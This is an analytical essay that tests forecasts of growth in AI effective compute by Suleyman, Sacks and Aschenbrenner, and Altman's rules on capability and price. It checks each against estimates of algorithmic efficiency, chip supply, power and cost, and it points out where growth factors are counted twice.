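In *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 8 April), Suleyman (2026) described a trillionfold increase since 2010 and forecast another thousandfold increase in effective compute by the end of 2028. That leaves about 2.7 years, so effective compute would have to grow about 13-fold a year, doubling roughly every three months.

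The trillion is the ratio between about 10^14 FLOP for early systems and over 10^26 for today's. The essay calls this growth in "training data", but FLOP measure computation. For compute to increase a trillionfold in 16 years, it must grow 5.6 times a year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate of four to five times a year since 2010, which would multiply compute by between 4 billion and 150 billion over 16 years. Suleyman's figure is higher, probably because he started from a system that used much less compute than the largest of its day.

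In a post on X two weeks later, Suleyman (2026) combined the two figures into "1000x the existing 1,000,000,000,000x". But the trillion is growth in raw training compute alone, while the thousand also includes better algorithms. If raw compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will contribute a factor of only about 77 to the thousand. To express both periods in effective compute, he would have to multiply the trillion by the gains in algorithms since 2010, which would be another factor of about 40 million if efficiency tripled every year. His combined figure therefore understates past growth in effective compute.

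### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a newer model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took less than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute but had a much longer time horizon. On that measure, algorithms became more than four times as efficient between March 2023 and August 2025. The full gain is hard to estimate because no one knows the minimum compute needed to match GPT-4 in 2025.

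In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) measured performance by how well models predict text. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a model that separates the effect of more compute and data from the effect of a later date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). The data end before reasoning models, so the figure is best treated as a description of past progress.

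*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) uses benchmarks instead. It puts models that had taken different tests on a common scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. The central estimate is that it falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

It makes sense that benchmarks show faster progress than text prediction, because a developer can teach a model to reason through mathematics problems without making it much better at guessing the next word of an encyclopedia article. Some of the gain may also come from better training data, or from letting the finished model work longer on each answer. Whether these count as better algorithms depends partly on the definition, and their effects are hard to measure separately because companies say so little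 about how they train their models.

In December 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated a still higher rate, 16 to 60 times a year. This is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a result falls after a frontier model has achieved it. Developers who are catching up have the advantage of knowing that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The developer of the world's best model has no better model to copy, so catch-up rates are probably a poor guide to how fast effective compute grows at the frontier, which is the most natural reading of Suleyman's forecast.

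### Gains that depend on scale

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but this multiplication is straightforward only if a better algorithm saves the same share of compute for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate, based on 2024 work by Ho and colleagues, that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and found that those inventions accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other inventions, whose effects they estimated from the literature, contributed less than another factor of 10.

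Most of the missing gain depended on size. The researchers trained older recurrent networks and transformers (the design behind today's language models) at several scales, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. After accounting for this, they could explain a gain of 6,930 times for large models, mostly from the switch to transformers. Small models gained less than 100 times in eleven years, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

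A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's error falls as C^(−a) with an old algorithm and as C^(−b) with a new one, where b is greater than a. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old algorithm needs C^(b/a), so the efficiency gain is

C^(b/a − 1).

If b/a is 1.1, the gain is 100 times at 10^20 FLOP and about 400 times at 10^26. If b equals a, the exponent is zero, so the gain doesn't depend on C.

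Part of the measured gain from algorithms exists only because developers also had more compute. If compute grows more slowly than expected, algorithmic efficiency may too, and a forecast that treats the two as independent would then overestimate both.

Gains can also depend on how much data is available. Many models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. By Nesov's reading of published experiments, using one parameter in eight gives a model the benefit of about 3 times as much compute, and using one in thirty gives about 6 times. But such models also need correspondingly more training text. Nesov expects the largest model of 2028 to have 15 times the compute of the largest model of 2026, and moving from one in eight to one in thirty should double the gain to 30 times. He also expects the 2028 model to have less than a quarter of the data it could ideally use, so he lowers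 the figure to perhaps 20. This estimate covers only the initial training on text and includes no other algorithmic advances.

### From 77 times to three million

The table shows how much effective compute would grow over the 2.7 years of Suleyman's forecast at different rates of algorithmic progress. The third column assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The last column assumes 2.5-fold growth a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the computing power of newly sold AI chips.

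| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Compute growing 5 times a year | Compute growing 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No progress; bottom of the 2025 range | 77 | 12 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1,500 | 230 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 9,700 | 1,500 |
| 16 | MIRI team, low end, catch-up only | 140,000 | 21,000 |
| 50 | Top of the 2025 range | 3 million | 460,000 |

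With fivefold compute growth, an efficiency gain of only 2.6 times a year is enough for a thousandfold increase. Suleyman's forecast is therefore cautious on the central estimates, if the compute trend holds.

But the range is too wide for the forecast to be a good test of anything. No one will be able to observe effective compute in December 2028. A direct check would require training a model with the methods of April 2026 on a thousand times the compute used then, to see whether it matched the best model of 2028, and nobody will pay for that. Whoever scores the forecast will have to choose a published estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and could honestly report anything from a clear failure to a result thousands of times above the target. Suleyman could fix this by saying now which estimate to use. David Sacks's millionfold forecast multiplies in further factors, each with its own uncertainty.

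### Chips, power, money and time

The other assumption behind a thousandfold increase is that training compute can keep growing fivefold a year until the end of 2028. Epoch AI thinks the trends it tracks in the scale of training are on course to continue through 2030, but there are several reasons to doubt that compute will keep growing this fast.

The supply of chips is growing half as fast. If the largest run grows 5 times a year and the world's computing capacity grows 2.5 times, that run's share has to double every year, unless the run lasts longer. Over 2.7 years, the share would rise about 6.5 times. It has some room to grow, because the leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that they may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total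 production. Speeding up production would be hard when companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes the two companies as on track to control most usable compute within a few years, because they can outbid everyone else. If so, most of the room to increase their share will be gone before the period of Suleyman's forecast ends. They also need chips to serve their customers. Heffernan estimates that running finished models takes about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026.

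Power and construction limit training compute, and part of that limit can already be seen. Infobae calculates that 400,000 GPUs of Astra's generation would need about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A six-month run ending in December 2028 has to start that June, so a new site for it would have had to be under construction by about the middle of 2026.

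One such site is Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Running at 40% of peak speed for six months, the whole site could do between 2.3 × 10^28 and 4.6 × 10^28 operations, depending on the number format. That is 18 to 35 times Nesov's figure for the largest models of 2026, well short of 77 times. A company could use more compute by training one model across several sites, if it can move data between them fast enough.

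Money is a less rigid limit. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models multiplies by about 3.5 each year. Infobae estimates that Astra's run cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so on this trend the largest run at the end of 2028 would cost roughly $9 billion to $18 billion. A company with OpenAI's or Google's access to capital could probably raise that. The trend would pass $10 billion between the middle of 2028 and early 2029. Suleyman said in 2023 that a $10 billion run was at least five years away, and that may prove much more accurate than his thousandfold forecast from the same interview.

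Longer runs have also added to training compute, by about 1.5 times a year since 2018 according to an Epoch AI estimate that Heffernan cites. But runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI made this argument in *The Longest Training Run* (2022). In a simple version of it, the amount of useful training a dollar buys improves by a factor of G each year, and the developer fixes both chips and methods at the start. A run of L years that has to finish on a given date starts L years earlier, with tools that are worse by a factor of G^L. It therefore achieves an amount of training proportional to

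L / G^L,

which is greatest when L = 1 / ln G. If algorithms improve 3 times a year and chips give 1.49 times more performance per dollar, G is about 4.5 and the best length is eight months. That is a little over twice the length of Astra's run, so longer runs can contribute one more doubling and not much else. If algorithms improve 6 times a year, the best length falls to five and a half months. Faster progress in algorithms therefore leaves less to gain from longer runs.

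A more realistic range for the growth of the largest run by the end of 2028 may be 15 to 35 times. The low end is Nesov's projection, and the high end assumes a run that uses all of Hyperion. For effective compute to grow a thousandfold by then, algorithms would have to become 3.5 to 4.7 times more efficient each year. That rate lies between the central estimates that Ho and colleagues published in 2024 and 2025, so Suleyman's second forecast is about as likely as not to come true. Sam Altman's two rules address the separate question of how much more capable a thousandfold increase would make AI.

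## David Sacks's millionfold by 2029: multiplying trends together

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, multiplied three trends in a May 2025 forecast, one more than Suleyman did in 2026. He made the forecast on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts. According to a transcript of the episode, he expected a hundredfold gain in each of "the models, the chips, and the data centers" within four years, which he equated with the end of the presidential term. Multiplying the three gave him "a million x increase".

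Four years after the episode is May 2029, but the presidential term ends in January 2029. A millionfold gain requires growth of about 32 times a year to meet the later deadline and 43 times a year to meet the earlier one. The calculations below use the later deadline because it is more favorable to Sacks's forecast.

A hundredfold gain in four years requires growth of about 3.2 times a year. For models, that is close to the 2024 estimate that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year (81 times in four years). It is also close to the measured growth of the world's AI computing capacity. But the chips are a weak point, because Sacks probably counted them twice. When he multiplied his three factors, he renamed them "the algorithms, the chips, and then the raw compute that's available", and the raw compute available already depends on how fast the chips are.

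### When to multiply growth rates

Multiplying growth rates works when the quantity of interest is, by definition, a product. The computing power of a data centre is

C = n × s,

where n is the number of chips and s is their average speed. If n grows by a factor of a and s by a factor of b, C grows by a × b. Pilz and colleagues found that in leading AI supercomputers both grew by 1.6 times a year, and 1.6 × 1.6 is about 2.6, which matches the measured growth of 2.5 up to rounding.

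Double counting happens when one factor already includes another. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more AI chips designed with Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The chips' combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful. Multiplying the doubled computing power by 1.2 would count the better chips twice.

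The factors also have to describe the same system. If a city runs twice as many buses and each carries twice as many people, it can move four times as many passengers, but their trips are no faster.

A forecast that extends each trend separately and multiplies the results also assumes that growth in one won't slow growth in the other. Multiplying past growth rates doesn't require this assumption, because total computing power always equals the number of chips times the computing power of each. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5 times the computing power of the H100, and estimates that a B200 costs about $37,000 and an H100 about $25,000. A company that switches to B200s on a fixed budget can buy only about two-thirds as many chips, so its computing power rises by a factor of about 1.7. If electricity is the limit, the factor is only about 1.5, because a B200 is rated at 1,200 watts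 and an H100 at 700.

### The world's AI computing capacity

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit that accounts for chip speed. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the conversion uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second, so a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. That is 119 times over four years, so if Sacks's third factor is total computing capacity, his figure of 100 was reasonable. But total capacity already includes the improvement in chips, so it should be multiplied only by the gain in algorithms. If that gain is 3 times a year, the product over four years is about 9,600, roughly a hundredth of his million. Sacks's own numbers give 10,000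 when chips aren't counted twice, so the double counting explains nearly all of the gap.

The estimates are uncertain, but even their high ends fall short of a millionfold increase. The top of the interval for capacity and the top of the 2024 interval for algorithms (5.3 times a year) together give an increase of about 220,000 times.

Growth may also have slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. It saw signs of a further slowdown but couldn't rule out chance or a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips.

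An index built by Epoch AI is more favourable to Sacks. It includes memory and the links between chips, which affect how well hardware runs AI agents but which peak speed doesn't measure. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year on this index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. That is a single year's growth, so extending it over four years is a guess.

The table compounds each rate over four years. The last column also includes an 81-fold algorithmic gain, even in the row for Sacks, who assumed a 100-fold gain.

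| Measure of computing capacity | Yearly factor | Four years | Including algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, trend in sales since 2022 | 3.3 | 119 | 9,600 |
| World, trend in sales since 2024 | 2.5 | 39 | 3,200 |
| World, capacity to run agents, one year of data | 4.6 | 450 | 36,000 |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 116 | 9,400 |
| Sacks's chips and data centres, multiplied | 10 | 10,000 | 810,000 |

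Sacks may have used "data centers" to mean the number of chips in them. That would avoid double counting, but the chips would have to become 100 times faster while their number also grew 100 times. Total computing power would then grow tenfold a year, three times the measured rate.

Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales separate the speed of chips from their number. In the third quarter of 2022, Nvidia sold about 221,000 AI chips, with the combined computing power of 74,000 H100s. Three years later it sold about 1.03 million, with the power of 2.37 million H100s. The number of chips sold had grown 1.7 times a year and the speed of the average chip 1.9 times. Sacks expected 100 times from each, but four more years at those rates would make chips 13 times faster and the number sold per quarter 8 times larger, which is about 100 times in total.

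A millionfold increase is barely possible on either reading. If capacity grows 119 times, algorithms would have to become about 9.6 times more efficient each year to make up the rest. That is above the central estimates of 3 and 6, but within the very wide range of the benchmark-based study.

### Capacity shared among millions of users

A hundredfold increase in world capacity wouldn't give any one model a hundred times more compute. A model's training compute is the world's capacity, times the developer's share of it, times the fraction of that share used for the run, times the length of the run. GPT-6 Astra trained on 100,000 GPUs, which is about 250,000 H100-equivalents if each has 2.5 times the power of an H100. Chip makers had already sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so Astra's run used around 1% of the world's supply. The rest was being used to train other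 models, answer users' questions or recommend videos, or hadn't been installed yet.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI's growth is therefore roughly the world's growth, 3, multiplied by the growth in OpenAI's share, 1.33. Multiplying these is valid, but the 1.33 can't last, because a share can't exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% and grow at these rates have about 80% after five years.

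The largest single data centre is a better guide to what one model could use. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At the time of the podcast, the largest was Colossus 1, with capacity equivalent to 200,000 H100s. About a year and a half later, Colossus 2 has reached 1.5 million, or 7.5 times as much. Sacks's factor of 100 requires only five- or sixfold growth by now. But this measure of capacity, too, includes the speed of the chips as well as their number.

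Sacks expected some of the gain to show up as lower prices and wider use rather than as better models. World capacity is the right measure of the total amount of work AI can do, and a millionfold increase in that work could matter a great deal even if no single model became much more capable.

Double counting is possible here too. Some writers who expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, estimate how many copies of a model the world could run. They multiply a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing capacity by a tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance, the trend that Sam Altman's second rule describes. The result is growth by a factor of 25 a year, or 95 trillion over a decade. One of these writers has since described the result as an illustration, not a forecast.

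But prices fall partly because newer chips do more work per dollar, and those chips are also part of the growth in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that chips' cost-effectiveness improves by about 30% a year. Removing that improvement from the price trend leaves combined growth of about 19 times a year, or 7 trillion times in a decade, which is 14 times smaller than the total with the overlap included.

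### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more careful calculation of this kind in June 2024, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*. He counted growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which let him add trends together instead of multiplying them. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Together, they would make effective compute grow tenfold a year.

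Unlike Sacks, he applied both factors to the training of the best models. Faster chips and more chips both raise training compute, and he counted that increase once.

He thought the largest training run by the end of 2027 would very likely have 100 times GPT-4's compute, and that 1,000 times was plausible. He expected a gain of between 10 and 1,000 times from algorithms, with 100 as his best guess. Combining these ranges, effective compute would increase between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

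His headline figure was about 100,000 times "over four years", but his yearly rates give only 10,000 in that time. Over the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027, they give about 63,000, which is closer to his figure.

Aschenbrenner used past models to predict how much capability more effective compute would bring. He estimated that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and that algorithms improved 10- to 100-fold between the two. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, though he admitted the comparison was imperfect. He reasoned that another increase of similar size should bring a similar jump in capability, and called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do an AI researcher's job.

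This step is weaker than the arithmetic. Even if the next 100,000-fold increase improves AI as much as the last one did, school years are not a fixed unit of capability, and the calculation doesn't show how far past high school the next increase should take it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

He has been about right on training compute. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year implies that the largest training run by September 2026 would use about 55 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 is 62 times, and the rough calculation for Astra gives 30 to 100 times. Suleyman's forecast for the same month was 1,000 times.

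The path was uneven. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used only about 3 times GPT-4's compute, while the projected line had reached 16 times. Aschenbrenner also projected slower growth than the trend, which Epoch AI estimates at a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

The hundredfold run that he thought very likely by the end of 2027 should be feasible. Astra may already have come close to that size, and OpenAI's next model would pass it if Huang is right about the 400,000 GPUs. A thousandfold run by then looks unlikely, because it would need all of Colossus 2 for 7 to 13 months, and Hyperion won't be large enough until January 2028.

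His rate for algorithms agrees with the 2024 estimate of 3 times a year, but he took it partly from an early account of that research, so the agreement isn't independent evidence for his rate.

Aschenbrenner expected models to become something like "drop-in remote worker replacements". Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 its staff tried Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from their own work. None met the standard they set for an employee. This was only one employer's test, and Aschenbrenner's forecast has another year to run.

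Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at OpenAI's public prices, has recently doubled about every month. The researchers evidently find the agents useful, but this growth doesn't show that an agent could take over a researcher's job.

### Post-training and the factor of 45

Aschenbrenner described a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". A model may have learned a skill during its main training run but fail to use it because nobody has taught it to follow instructions, let it reason in steps or given it tools. Developers can fix this with further training and software built around the model. He expected these fixes to turn chatbots into agents, but he left them out of his graph of effective compute.

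Leaving them out was sensible, because such gains are hard to express as a multiple. The usual method is to estimate how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. If a model with training compute C and a new technique performs as well as a model with training compute kC and no new technique, the technique is worth a factor of k.

But k depends on the task. A calculator may help as much as an enormous increase in training compute when the task is long multiplication, and not at all when it is translating a poem. For a question about this morning's news, no amount of training compute can replace a web search, so k doesn't exist. An average across tasks depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the techniques.

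Some writers who expect an intelligence explosion multiply training compute (5 times a year), algorithmic efficiency (3 times) and post-training improvements (3 times, a figure they credit to Anthropic) to get 45 times a year. Over four years, that compounds to about 4.1 million times, which is more than Sacks's million even though they don't mention data centres.

Whether post-training overlaps with algorithmic efficiency depends on how researchers measured efficiency. The factor of 3 comes from text prediction, which post-training does little to improve, so the two factors are largely separate. The later estimate of 6 times a year comes from benchmark scores, which already reflect much of what post-training adds. A forecaster who uses the 6 should therefore leave out the post-training factor and multiply 5 by 6 to get 30 times a year.

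Post-training can also overlap with training compute. Developers now use a good deal of computation to teach models to reason, and estimates of total training compute include it where possible. If the improvement comes from that extra computation, a separate factor for post-training counts the improvement again. To avoid this, researchers would have to compare techniques at the same total training compute. Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, which none of the three factors includes.

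At 30 times a year, effective compute would grow about 810,000 times in four years, close to Sacks's million. If training compute grew 3.9 times a year, as it did between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the figure would fall to about 300,000. So Sacks could defend something near his number as a forecast of the best model's effective compute if he accepted the benchmark-based estimate, with its range from 1 to 50, and stopped counting "the chips" as a separate factor.

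## Sam Altman's two rules: capability grows with the logarithm of resources, and its price falls tenfold a year

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so we could correctly forecast a millionfold increase and still not know how much more capable AI would become. Sam Altman proposed a rule for this in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The main resources are training compute, data and inference compute, which is the computation a finished model uses to answer. His second rule is that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months".

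A logarithm rises by the same amount every time the underlying number grows tenfold. If Altman is right, going from 10 to 100 units of resources adds as much intelligence as going from 1 to 10 did. Suleyman's thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps and Sacks's millionfold increase is six, so the larger forecast implies only twice the gain of the smaller one.

The logarithm rule also makes "N times more intelligent" meaningless, because the ratio depends on the unit used to measure compute. GPT-4's training compute was about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which has a base-10 logarithm of 25.3. A thousand times as much compute has a logarithm of 28.3, which is 1.12 times as large. If we count compute in units of 10^21 FLOP instead, the logarithms are 4.3 and 7.3, and the ratio is about 1.7. The difference is 3 in both cases. Altman's definition therefore makes intelligence an interval scale, like temperature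 in Celsius.

### From compute to prediction error

Altman relies on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources behind it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss falls as a power law when training compute grows, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so

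L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is loss and C is training compute. Ten times the compute cuts loss by 11%, a thousand times cuts it by 29%, and a million times cuts it by half.

Later versions of the law add a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly:

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α).

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns that different experiments give different slopes and that the law describes only the range in which researchers fitted it. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of another millionfold increase in compute.

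A small fall in loss can still bring large gains on tasks. One reason is that loss has a floor that no model can get below. If a model's loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, a fall to 1.85 cuts the loss by only 7.5%, but that is half of the possible reduction. Another reason is that a new skill may affect very few tokens. A model that learns to multiply will predict the digits after an equals sign much better, but ordinary text contains so few of these digits that the average loss hardly changes.

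Small improvements also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing a 138-step task, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can do.

### What a thousandfold increase has been worth

Past trends give a rough conversion from effective compute to measures of what models can do. Effective compute has grown about 15 times a year, if training compute grew 5 times and algorithms became 3 times more efficient. Over roughly the same recent period, the best score on the ECI has risen about 15 points a year. Time horizons have grown about 8 times a year, which means doubling every four months. (The website Globaia cites a doubling time of 129 days from METR, which is about 7 times a year.)

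Fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute is 1.18 orders of magnitude a year (log10(15) = 1.18). Each tenfold increase has therefore come with about 13 more index points (15/1.18) and time horizons about 5.9 times as long (8^(1/1.18)). A thousandfold increase would correspond to 38 points and a time horizon about 200 times as long. Under the 2020 law, the same increase cuts loss by only 29%, so the apparent return on compute depends almost entirely on the choice of measure.

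The factor of 200 is also sensitive to the trends that go into it. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | ECI points per tenfold | Time horizon after a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 200 times as long |
| ECI rises 14 points a year | 12 | 200 |
| Algorithms become 6 times more efficient a year | 10 | 70 |
| Time horizons grow 3.6 times a year (METR's long-run trend) | 13 | 26 |
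| Time horizons grow 17 times a year (METR's trend since 2024) | 13 | 1,400 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 give a partial check on the conversion, although both models helped to set the trends. Training compute grew 3.1 times between them, and threefold yearly gains in efficiency over 2.4 years multiply that by 14, so effective compute grew about 44 times. The conversion predicts that this would add 21 index points and make the time horizon 18 times as long. The index actually rose 24 points, and the time horizon became 26 or 61 times as long, depending on METR's task suite. The prediction is about right for the index but too low for the time horizon, perhaps because GPT-5 reasons before it answers and the conversion ignores inference compute.

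The conversion fails badly for some pairs of models. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out within weeks of each other, so their developers probably had similar algorithms. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute, so its time horizon should have been almost five times as long, but it was slightly shorter. The conversion describes the industry's average progress over time and can't predict what one company will get from one larger run.

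Even as an average, it assumes that past correlations will hold and that compute caused all of the progress. Anything else that grew exponentially over the same years would fit just as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth of roughly 140% a year in the headcount of AI laboratories since ChatGPT. By the same arithmetic, each tenfold increase in staff coincided with a gain of about 40 index points. These trends alone can't separate the effects of staff and compute. The slower progress that Epoch AI found among non-reasoning models also suggests that the training method matters as well as the amount of compute.

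The conversion is also hard to believe for very large increases. Sacks's millionfold increase would make time horizons 40,000 times as long, so a one-hour horizon would become about 20 years of full-time work. No one has a set of tasks that could test this.

Altman sees no reason to spend less despite logarithmic returns, because he claims that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He gives no measurement in the essay to support this, and the scaling laws don't cover social or economic effects.

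### More computation for each answer

Kaplan and colleagues' law covers only training, while Altman's rule also covers the resources used to run a model. The best-known evidence that the rule holds for running a model is a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the chart as showing that 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from around 20% to around 80%. 100 times more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from its successes, raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

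The philosopher Toby Ord calculated from these slopes that matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI treats his figure with caution because OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, the chart has few points, and better training methods have probably increased the gain from reinforcement learning since then.

o1's score can't keep rising by 30 points with each tenfold increase in compute, because the next increase would take it past 100%. *The Price of Progress* therefore uses an S-shaped curve, on which each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. For o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the ratio of right to wrong answers from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, or 4 for each tenfold increase. On this curve, another tenfold increase would raise the score from 80% to about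 94%.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, shows a similar pattern in dollars. Among the models with the best scores for their cost, a score of about 88% costs under $3 for the whole test and 95% costs about $8. The last 3.5 points cost another $20. Each extra dollar adds fewer percentage points, but the share of wrong answers falls from 12% to 5% and then to 1.5%, by roughly the same factor as the cost rises. The last $20 may therefore be worth spending for someone who needs very few errors.

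### The price of a fixed capability

Altman's price rule is about the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. To measure this cost, researchers choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date.

Altman's own example fits the price rule poorly. He wrote that the price per token fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of only about 22 in those 16 months. GPT-4o launched at $5 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, which was 6 and 4 times cheaper than GPT-4. He probably meant the smaller GPT-4o mini, which launched at $0.15 and $0.60, or 200 and 100 times cheaper than GPT-4.

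Early studies of token prices found faster falls than under Altman's rule. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19 times a year. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 9 to 900 times a year, with a median of 50, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* dates the underlying prices to between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI has since called that analysis less than ideal as evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably vulnerable to developers tuning their models for the tests.

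*The Price of Progress* instead measured the cost of running whole benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025, including the extra tokens that reasoning models write. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of about 3 a year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest. But the cost of running the best models on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. A company that always wants the best model may therefore pay more each year even though last year's performance is getting much cheaper.

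In September 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls 13-fold a year. Its researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and also counted every token. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. An OpenAI model of the o3 family answered about 81% of them correctly for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less.

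The price of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages. On average, it falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches a given level of performance. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. Altman's tenfold a year lies between these rates, so it underestimates the early fall and overestimates the later one. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up, though they didn't test this. If they are right, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than better technology.

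### The dispute over price per task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall with a different method. Zhu adjusted AI prices for quality, as statistical agencies do for computers, using the posted prices of hundreds of models and a capability score estimated from benchmarks. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a factor of only 1.7 a year. The 95% interval for the annual fall is 10% to 59%.

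Developers barely changed the prices of models already on sale. The price of a given level of capability fell because better models came out at similar prices, and half of that fall came in two months of 2025. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

The gap between 1.7 and 13 arises partly because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Emberson and Roodman assume a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. The rate also varies with the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7 for the lowest. Zhu's result also depends on which benchmarks make up the capability score. Removing six that may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under one statistical treatment it reduced the estimated yearly fall from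 59% to 32%.

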